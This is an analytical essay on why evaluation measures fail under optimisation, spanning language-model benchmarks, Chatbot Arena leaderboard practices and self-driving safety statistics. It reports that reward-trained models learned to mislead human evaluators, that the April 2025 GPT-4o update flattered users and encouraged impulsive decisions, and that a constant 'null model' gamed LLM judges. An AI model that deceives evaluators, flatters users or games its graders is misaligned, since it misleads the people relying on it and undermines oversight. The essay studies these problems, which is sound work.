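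Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task either way and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not trying less hard with the trained models. Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the case, made more mistakes after the models were trained, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people. When the team trained the models on correctness itself, they became more accurate and misled people much less when they were wrong, which suggests that the reward was the cause.

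The programming result depends partly on a deliberately weak reward, but that reward was a plausible imitation of the evaluators. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one evaluator and another. Evaluators with more time or expertise might have done better, and giving right answers might have been easier for a stronger model than defending wrong ones. The study also covered only two small models and two tasks. It still shows that new people, new questions and blind comparison are not enough to make approval a reliable measure when the training reward imitates approval. Wen and colleagues could detect the problem only because their tasks had answer keys.

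### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviews a new model. Automatic tests measure mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experts talk to the model in what staff call "vibe checks". Safety tests can block a release. Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. In principle, this process separates evaluation from the training objective much more than a single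 win rate does.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and the A/B test used the same kind of rating. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so both the reward and the test could favour flattery. The A/B test looked good. The automatic tests generally did too, because none of those required for release measured sycophancy.

Some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, although they didn't name sycophancy as the problem. The numbers were positive, and OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions because users in the A/B test had liked it. OpenAI later described this decision as "the wrong call".

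The case doesn't show what training on users' ratings did by itself, because OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also found that the model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases. The case is better evidence about what to report. The most useful warning came from the graders least like the training reward, and the company gave it less weight because it wasn't numerical.

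OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. A sycophancy test helps only with a fault the company already knows about. Acting on testers' impressions could also catch new faults, if the company does so even when the other results are favourable.

### Language models as judges

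AlpacaEval, a well-known benchmark, uses a version of GPT-4 as a judge to compare a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The judge favours long answers, so a developer could raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer.

In 2024 Dubois and colleagues introduced a correction for answer length. They fitted a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice from the identity of the competing model, the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers. They then used it to estimate what the win rate would have been if the answers had been equally long. Suppose a model wins 69 per cent of comparisons, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.8. If length accounts for all 0.8 in the statistical model, the corrected win rate is 50 per cent. The correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

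A correction of this kind removes one known bias and leaves the rest. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) shows this with a "null model" that ignores the question and always gives the same irrelevant answer. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. This was a deliberate attack, and anyone who read a few of the answers would have noticed it. But policies trained against reasoning judges also learned to fool Arena-Hard's judge, without anyone designing their answers to do so.

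A judge can favour a model without any attack if the judge also helped to train that model. Many developers train a smaller "student" model on examples written by a strong language model. The student picks up the strong model's habits, which that model then favours when it acts as a judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) finds that judges are clearly biased towards their own students. The bias was greater for smaller students and for some types of question, and hardest to detect where the judgement was subjective. Such a judge would still count as a held-out grader by the usual test if the developer never used its scores in training.

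Choosing a judge from another company reduces this risk, but perhaps not by much. Goel and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. They found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. Kim and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made especially similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. In the notation used for pairs of graders, ρ may be rising among the models that developers would choose as judges.

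### Public votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, rates models using human votes on new questions. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings on a scale like Elo's, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64 per cent of comparisons. Developers supply neither the questions nor the voters, so the evaluation appears well separated from training.

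Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that the largest developers had more influence over their scores than this suggests. They analysed about 2 million comparisons involving 243 models and found that developers could test several private versions of a model on the site, then release only the one that scored best. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Most of the team worked at or with Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose that the study grew out of Cohere's experience there.

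Singh and colleagues measured the advantage by entering the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, the best score rose steadily with the number of versions tested. The paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

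*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena's operators, says that the simulated gains depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. The operators put the gain at about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes, and say that it disappears as new votes arrive. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions would look about 14 points better than it is. The operators also point out that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, as one would expect from chance. But a developer who keeps the higher score still benefits from that chance difference.

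The two sides disagree more deeply when voters really do like some versions more than others. The operators say a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. If the winner's lead is real, new votes will confirm it. New votes can correct a lucky score, but they come from the same kind of grader. If a version wins because it flatters people or confidently makes false claims, new voters will probably like it too.

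Llama 4 shows how a developer can use such feedback. Meta entered an "experimental" version of its Maverick model on the leaderboard. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the site's operators as saying that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". The operators promised to add the publicly downloadable version and tighten their rules. Anyone who downloaded Llama 4 because of its ranking would have got a different model from the one the public had voted for.

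### Training on the arena's questions

Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google received 20.4 and 19.2 per cent of the prompts on the site, compared with 29.7 per cent for 83 open-weight models combined. Visitors often ask similar questions, and 7.3 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month.

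To see how much these data could help, they trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of arena data and tested them on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. They used GPT-4o to compare the models' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the models' general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
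|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112 per cent. LMArena replies that this result is not evidence about Chatbot Arena itself, because the experiment used a fixed set of questions and no human voters. Singh and colleagues chose Arena-Hard because its rankings closely match the live site's, but the match may weaken once a developer trains on similar data.

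They interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains are specific to the arena. The scores are also compatible with real improvement, because a model that has practised on people's actual questions may answer such questions better without learning more facts. Human ratings of the three models' answers to questions from outside the arena would distinguish the two explanations better than an exam can.

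### What the operators changed

In September 2025 the site's operators, who now call themselves Arena, introduced a "preliminary" label for models that developers had tested anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes arrive after the public release, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The same month they began to remove votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In May 2026 they corrected for two biases in a new type of comparison that starts mid-conversation. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies.

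Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, still lets every developer test several private versions, as far as capacity allows. Arena privately shares the results with the developer, along with conversation data to help improve the model. The developer can withdraw a private version before testing is complete. Once a public model enters testing, its developer can't stop the process or suppress the score. A developer who puts a model on the site just before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, which addresses the confusion over Llama 4.

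Singh and colleagues had asked the site to go further by publishing every private version's score and limiting each developer to a few versions at once, such as three. The preliminary label deals with luck, which is the smaller part of their complaint if the operators' estimate is right. It does not address developers who use the site to learn what voters like.

In July 2026 Arena added a different function, which measures factuality. Arena takes a random sample of comparisons, splits the answers into claims and uses AI agents to check the verifiable ones on the web. An answer wins on factuality if its claims are, on average, more likely to be true than the other answer's. Arena has labelled more than 2 million claims this way, and about 87 per cent of those from ordinary text conversations were true.

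Factuality scores correlated positively but weakly with how much voters liked the models, and most of the models that voters ranked highest lost points as factuality was given more weight. OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's models generally rose or held steady, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or held steady. One reason for the weak correlation, according to Arena, is that a long answer full of facts can look thorough and win the vote even though some of the facts are wrong. The result fits Wen and colleagues' finding that people are poor at spotting errors in a limited time, and it comes from a far larger and more realistic set of questions, but it is not evidence that training on votes caused the errors.

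The factuality score is a useful second measure because its errors should differ from the voters'. But a model that makes no checkable claims can't lose on factuality. Arena therefore offers a ranking that combines votes with the factuality score, which has a default weight of 25 per cent, so that an unhelpful model can't reach the top by saying nothing. Readers can change the weight to see the two components separately. The agents that check the claims are language models, and a developer who optimised the combined score would have an incentive to learn what they miss.

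Two weeks later Arena introduced AutoEval, which replaces the voters with a reward model trained on millions of their past votes. It can rank a new model in under an hour. In a test on models released after April 2026, Arena found a rank correlation of more than 0.98 with the live ratings. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the better one over 90 per cent of the time. Arena suggests that developers use it to shortlist candidates before a full test with human voters.

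A developer who followed this advice would choose models using a reward model trained to predict the votes that later determine the reported score. Arena measured the high correlation mostly on models released before developers could use AutoEval to choose them. ROUGE's agreement with labellers disappeared once training had changed the summaries. AutoEval is a much better predictor than ROUGE, and selection changes a model less than training does. But to know whether the correlation still holds, Arena would need to repeat the comparison on models that developers chose with AutoEval.

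## Field statistics: disengagements and crashes of self-driving cars

Safety drivers judge self-driving cars much as voters judge chatbots. They sit behind the wheel while the software drives, and take over when they think it is about to make a mistake. Engineers call this a disengagement, and use the same word when the software switches itself off. For years the best-known measure of progress was the average distance between disengagements. Crashes are a much less subjective measure, but they are rare.

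### Training on the safety driver's interventions

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a small electric car to stay in its lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The reward was the car's forward speed, and each attempt ended when the safety driver took over, so the total reward grew with the distance the car drove without help. The team reported metres per disengagement, which is nearly the same function as the total reward.

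| Method | Training distance | Metres per disengagement in the test | Disengagements in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 7.35 | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 22.7 | 11 |
| Reinforcement learning from camera images | 298.8 m | 143.2 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning from compressed images | 195.5 m | – | 0 |

Both trained systems clearly beat the simple ones, but the test was too short to measure how good they were. If disengagements happen at random, a single one is compatible with a true average distance between disengagements of anywhere from a few dozen metres to several kilometres. A car that averaged 83 metres would complete the whole road without help one time in twenty. Kendall and colleagues also kept training until the test reward stopped rising and reported the best performance for each method, so they used the test score to select results as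 well as to measure them.

The number of miles per disengagement also depends on the safety driver. Suppose a car gets into ten awkward situations every 1,000 miles. A nervous driver who takes over in eight of them will record 125 miles per disengagement, and a relaxed one who takes over in two will record 500. If the car learns from these takeovers, it learns what that driver tolerates. A driver who doesn't mind passing close to parked cars won't correct this habit in training or count it as a fault in the test. Testing on a new road with the same driver would not reveal the problem, but testing with a stricter driver might.

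Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) left less to the driver's judgement in *LaND*. They trained a small robot to travel along pavements while a person followed with a remote control. The person intervened only when the robot hit an obstacle or entered the street or a driveway. A neural network learned from 17.4 kilometres of data, including 1,926 disengagements, to predict whether a series of steering commands would lead to a disengagement. The robot then chose the commands with the lowest predicted risk. It controlled only its heading, so it couldn't avoid disengagements by standing still.

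On 2.3 kilometres of pavement not in the training data, the robot averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements. A robot trained by imitation averaged 13.4 metres, and one trained with a version of Kendall and colleagues' method averaged 2.0. These distances imply about 26, 170 and 1,150 disengagements, so chance can't explain the differences. Kendall and colleagues' original system had managed 143 metres on its own road, which shows why distances from different routes aren't comparable.

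A second result is weaker. On another 1.3 kilometres of pavement, the average distance between disengagements rose from 101.2 to 218.3 metres after the robot trained on data from that stretch. Disengagements fell from about 13 to 6, but two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about one time in six. Any real improvement could also be specific to that stretch.

### California's disengagement reports

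In 2014 California began requiring companies that tested self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements every year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* mainly covered cases in which the car detected a failure of its own technology or "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the test driver to take control immediately. Companies also had to report their mileage, the type of road, who initiated each disengagement and what caused it. They did not have to give the exact route or rate how dangerous the event was.

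The companies decided which takeovers met the definition, and two honest companies could decide differently. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, wrote in its 2016 report that its test drivers took control as often as they felt necessary, sometimes for passengers' comfort, so someone had to judge which of those takeovers were needed for safety. Even California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later described the rule more broadly than its wording, saying in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

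The explanations could also be hard to interpret. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, complained that Waymo had given "perception discrepancies" as a frequent cause without saying what they were. Waymo explained the term only in a supplementary report that the DMV required.

A count of disengagements does not distinguish dangerous failures from unnecessary interventions. For *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) tested a self-driving van over 236 kilometres in a German suburb and reviewed the logs of all 30 disengagements. Twice the software lost its connection to the van during a turn, and the van nearly left the road. In another case the software lost track of a bus ahead and tried to accelerate into it. Several times the van merely got stuck behind parked vehicles. In six cases the van was driving safely and legally, and the safety driver intervened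 unnecessarily.

Each of these events adds one to the total. Leaving out the six unnecessary interventions would raise the average distance between disengagements from 7.9 to 9.8 kilometres without any change to the software. The individual events were more useful than the average. The van passed 312 of 316 traffic lights (98.7 per cent) without a disengagement, but the four failures showed the developers that their traffic-light classifier still needed work.

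### The 2019 figures and their critics

News reports nevertheless treated the average as a ranking. Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, gave these figures for 2019:

| Company | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| Waymo | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 12,221 |
| Zoox | About 1,700 |
| Apple | About 118 |

In California, Cruise tested only in San Francisco, while Waymo also tested in suburbs. Suppose a car disengages once every 500 miles in a city and once every 20,000 miles on a freeway. It averages 976 miles per disengagement if it drives half its miles in the city, and 4,082 if it drives only a tenth of them there. A difference in routes could therefore easily outweigh the 8 per cent gap between Waymo and Cruise. Tesla reported no disengagements, but it had driven only 12 miles.

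The companies at the top of the table also criticized the metric. Waymo said it gave no relevant insight into what the company's technology could do. Kyle Vogt of Cruise called the reports "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV". Chris Urmson, the head of Aurora, argued that the quality of the miles mattered more than the disengagement rate. Aurora was moving its testing from roads to simulation, so a public ranking based on road tests would have suited it badly.

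Waymo and Cruise also had an interest in avoiding public comparison, though their results were not poor. Google had earlier been happy to cite a similar figure. Automotive Fleet quotes it as saying that one type of disengagement had fallen from one every 785 miles in late 2014 to one every 5,318 miles a year later. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving vehicles, told Claims Journal that some objections were valid but others seemed disingenuous, because the companies did not explain each disengagement adequately.

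California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) repeats the regulator's own caution that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also left out all driving under deployment permits, which companies need to run a commercial service. A company's average could therefore exclude its most mature operations.

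### Feared and documented manipulation

Urmson also worried that if a company or the public judged cars by their disengagement rate, safety drivers might feel pressure not to intervene. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, has made the same argument. A driver who waits another second in a doubtful situation improves the company's average whenever nothing goes wrong, but the delay makes the test more dangerous and could lead to an injury.

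Urmson and Koopman were describing an incentive rather than a known case. In the German test the safety drivers made the opposite mistake and intervened too often, but they were working for a university and had no ranking to protect. A driver's reluctance to take over would also be hard to document, because a takeover that never happened leaves no record. The lack of proven cases is therefore only weak evidence that the pressure had no effect.

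The best-documented dispute over reporting followed a crash in October 2023, when a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged them 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. A regulator that relies on a company's recordings has to trust the company, whatever statistic it collects, whereas Kaggle can check results against answers it holds itself.

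### The measures that replaced disengagements

California dropped disengagement reports on 28 April 2026. The DMV says in its statement of reasons that it accepted the industry's argument that disengagements often happen for routine reasons and have little direct connection with safety. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the replacements, and California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set 26 August 2026 as the start of monthly reporting.

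| Measure | What a company must report | How the figure could improve without safer driving |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Takeovers in response to a malfunction that keeps the software from driving reliably | The company classifies more takeovers as precautionary |
| Immobilisations | Driverless cars stuck in a traffic lane until someone retrieves them or drives them, on the spot or remotely | Remote staff give the car advice instead of driving it, even if this takes longer |
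| Hard braking | Braking that slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | The car brakes more gently, even in an emergency |
| Mileage | Miles driven in autonomous mode | The company adds easy miles, which lowers every rate per mile |
| Crashes | Crashes that meet the federal reporting rules | The company avoids difficult roads or leaves crashes out |

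System failures may be easier to under-report than disengagements were. The German van once turned left across the path of an oncoming car hidden behind a bus. Its sensors were working, but its planning software could not allow for hidden traffic. The safety driver's takeover would have counted as a disengagement under California's old definition, because safe operation required it. Under the new definition, a company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned. If the DMV learned of the event, it might disagree, since its definition includes degraded performance and it can ask for more information.

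Immobilisations are harder to hide because they block traffic. San Francisco collected emergency calls about stationary cars, and the DMV learned of such incidents from news reports and social media before it required companies to report them. But a car that holds up traffic and then continues without a human driver may not count under the definition. During a power cut in December 2025, for example, Waymo cars stopped on San Francisco's roads because the traffic lights were out, but eventually completed their trips.

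Instruments can detect hard braking, so a company has little room to reinterpret an event, but it can change how the car brakes. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) when a pedestrian steps out. Once the brakes are on, the car stops in 14 metres if it decelerates at 8 m/s². At 4.9 m/s², just below the reporting threshold, it needs 23 metres. If the pedestrian is 18 metres away when braking begins, the harder braking prevents a collision, but the company has to report a braking event. With the gentler braking, there is no braking event to report, even though the car hits the pedestrian at about 7 metres per second (16 mph).

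A developer who used these reports as a training penalty could produce the second car. The reports are more useful as a separate measure, because unnecessary braking is a real fault. Federal investigators examined Cruise after its cars' sudden stops led to several rear-end collisions, and closed the case when the company corrected the software. The DMV tried to exclude harmless braking by setting a minimum duration and ignoring slower roads. It should still read the braking figures alongside crash figures, since a fall in hard braking could mean cars are anticipating danger better or failing to respond to it.

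The rules also let police officers issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. This is closer to independent evaluation because an officer decides what counts as a violation, but officers see only a small share of the driving.

### Comparing crash rates with human drivers

Crash reports cover the outcome that the other measures are meant to predict. They are hard to compare with human crashes because companies have had to report scratches that most drivers would ignore. To address this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the account of each incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, disregarding damage to expensive sensors. They judged that 64 of 372 incidents with driverless Waymo cars met or might meet this standard.

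Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles without a driver. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding motorways, which Waymo's cars did not use. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower overall, but the difference varied by city.

| City | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
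|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure means little because it rests on two Waymo crashes. The overall human rate weights Los Angeles heavily, though Waymo had driven only about a tenth of its miles there. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage in that city gives a reduction of 67 per cent, so this imbalance does not explain the result.

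The researchers' judgements matter more. Waymo's advantage would disappear if about 130 of the 308 incidents they rejected had been serious enough to report. They looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 16 per cent of rejected incidents across all companies. If the share was the same for Waymo's driverless cars, counting all of those incidents would still leave Waymo's crash rate about 41 per cent below the human rate.

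Easier routes could account for some of the remaining gap. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human crashes. This suggests that Waymo's cars spent more time on slow streets. The human figures also include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so they reflect how people actually drive rather than how well a careful person can. Injury rates need particular care because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside to hurt, which helps explain why Waymo's injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent than those of human drivers.

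Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers, because it was the only company to publish enough mileage. They found 41 similar crashes involving driverless Cruise cars but had no mileage data to calculate a rate. If publication is voluntary, companies with poor safety records have less reason to take part, and the public may see only the favourable results. California's new mileage reports should make such selective reporting harder.

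Waymo's own figures now cover a much longer distance, about 271 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo says its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated, and 82 per cent (841) fewer crashes that caused injuries of any severity.

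Waymo chose the benchmark and supplied the mileage, but its figures agree in direction with the independent study. Quartz (2026) reports that the research behind the figures has passed peer review. It also cites analysts who point out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The results may not carry over to new places or other companies.

### How many miles a rare event needs

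Serious crashes are too rare for a developer to adjust the software every few miles and see whether the rate has fallen. This makes the crash rate hard to over-optimise, but also slow to measure. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but drivers of average human ability would also have none over that distance about a third of the time.

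If fatal crashes happen at random with an average of one every 45 million miles, the probability of none in m million miles is

exp(−m/45)

If self-driving cars had fatal crashes at the average human rate, the chance of having none would fall to 5 per cent at about 136 million miles. A company would therefore need to cover that distance without a fatal crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its cars did better than the human average. If one fatal crash occurred, it would need about 215 million miles. In 2016, researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated that 275 million miles without a fatal crash were needed, using the lower national death rate for all types of road.

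Small improvements take far longer to confirm. If a fleet's fatal-crash rate were 20 per cent below the human rate, the fleet would have to drive about 3.6 billion miles before the difference reached two standard errors.

Serious injuries provide evidence sooner. Waymo's 95 per cent reduction amounts to 55 fewer crashes, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo's cars had about three. Three is a small number, but if the benchmark is right, the true reduction is still between about 85 and 99 per cent after allowing for chance.

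These totals combine years of driving by successive versions of the software. A new version could be worse, and miles driven by earlier versions wouldn't show it. Waymo's published totals grew by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, a new version would need roughly eight months to drive 136 million miles without a fatal crash. California requires only 50,000 miles of testing at each stage before a company can move a light vehicle to the next permit. Human drivers average about 0.2 police-reported crashes over that distance, so the requirement ensures some experience but can't establish a crash rate.

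### Training on a simulator's score

Developers need answers sooner, so they also test planners, the software that chooses a car's path, in simulation. NAVSIM, a benchmark from 2024, starts from recorded traffic scenes and scores the path a planner proposes for the next four seconds. Its PDM score is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C)/12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the road. Either can reduce the whole score to zero. TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time gap from a possible collision, EP measures progress and C measures comfort. An otherwise perfect path scores 0.83 if it makes only 60 per cent of the possible progress, and 0.58 if it leaves too small a safety gap.

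A computer can calculate this score for any number of proposed paths, so it is convenient as a reward. Two planners from 2025, ReCogDrive and AutoVLA, used it for reinforcement learning, which made the benchmark's reported metric part of their training objective. This rewards avoiding collisions more directly than training a planner to copy human drivers. But the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does, and the score covers only the first four seconds. Scoring the planner on new scenes would change the data but leave both limits in place. A longer simulation in which other drivers react could catch a planner that cuts in front of them or is heading for a collision in the fifth second.
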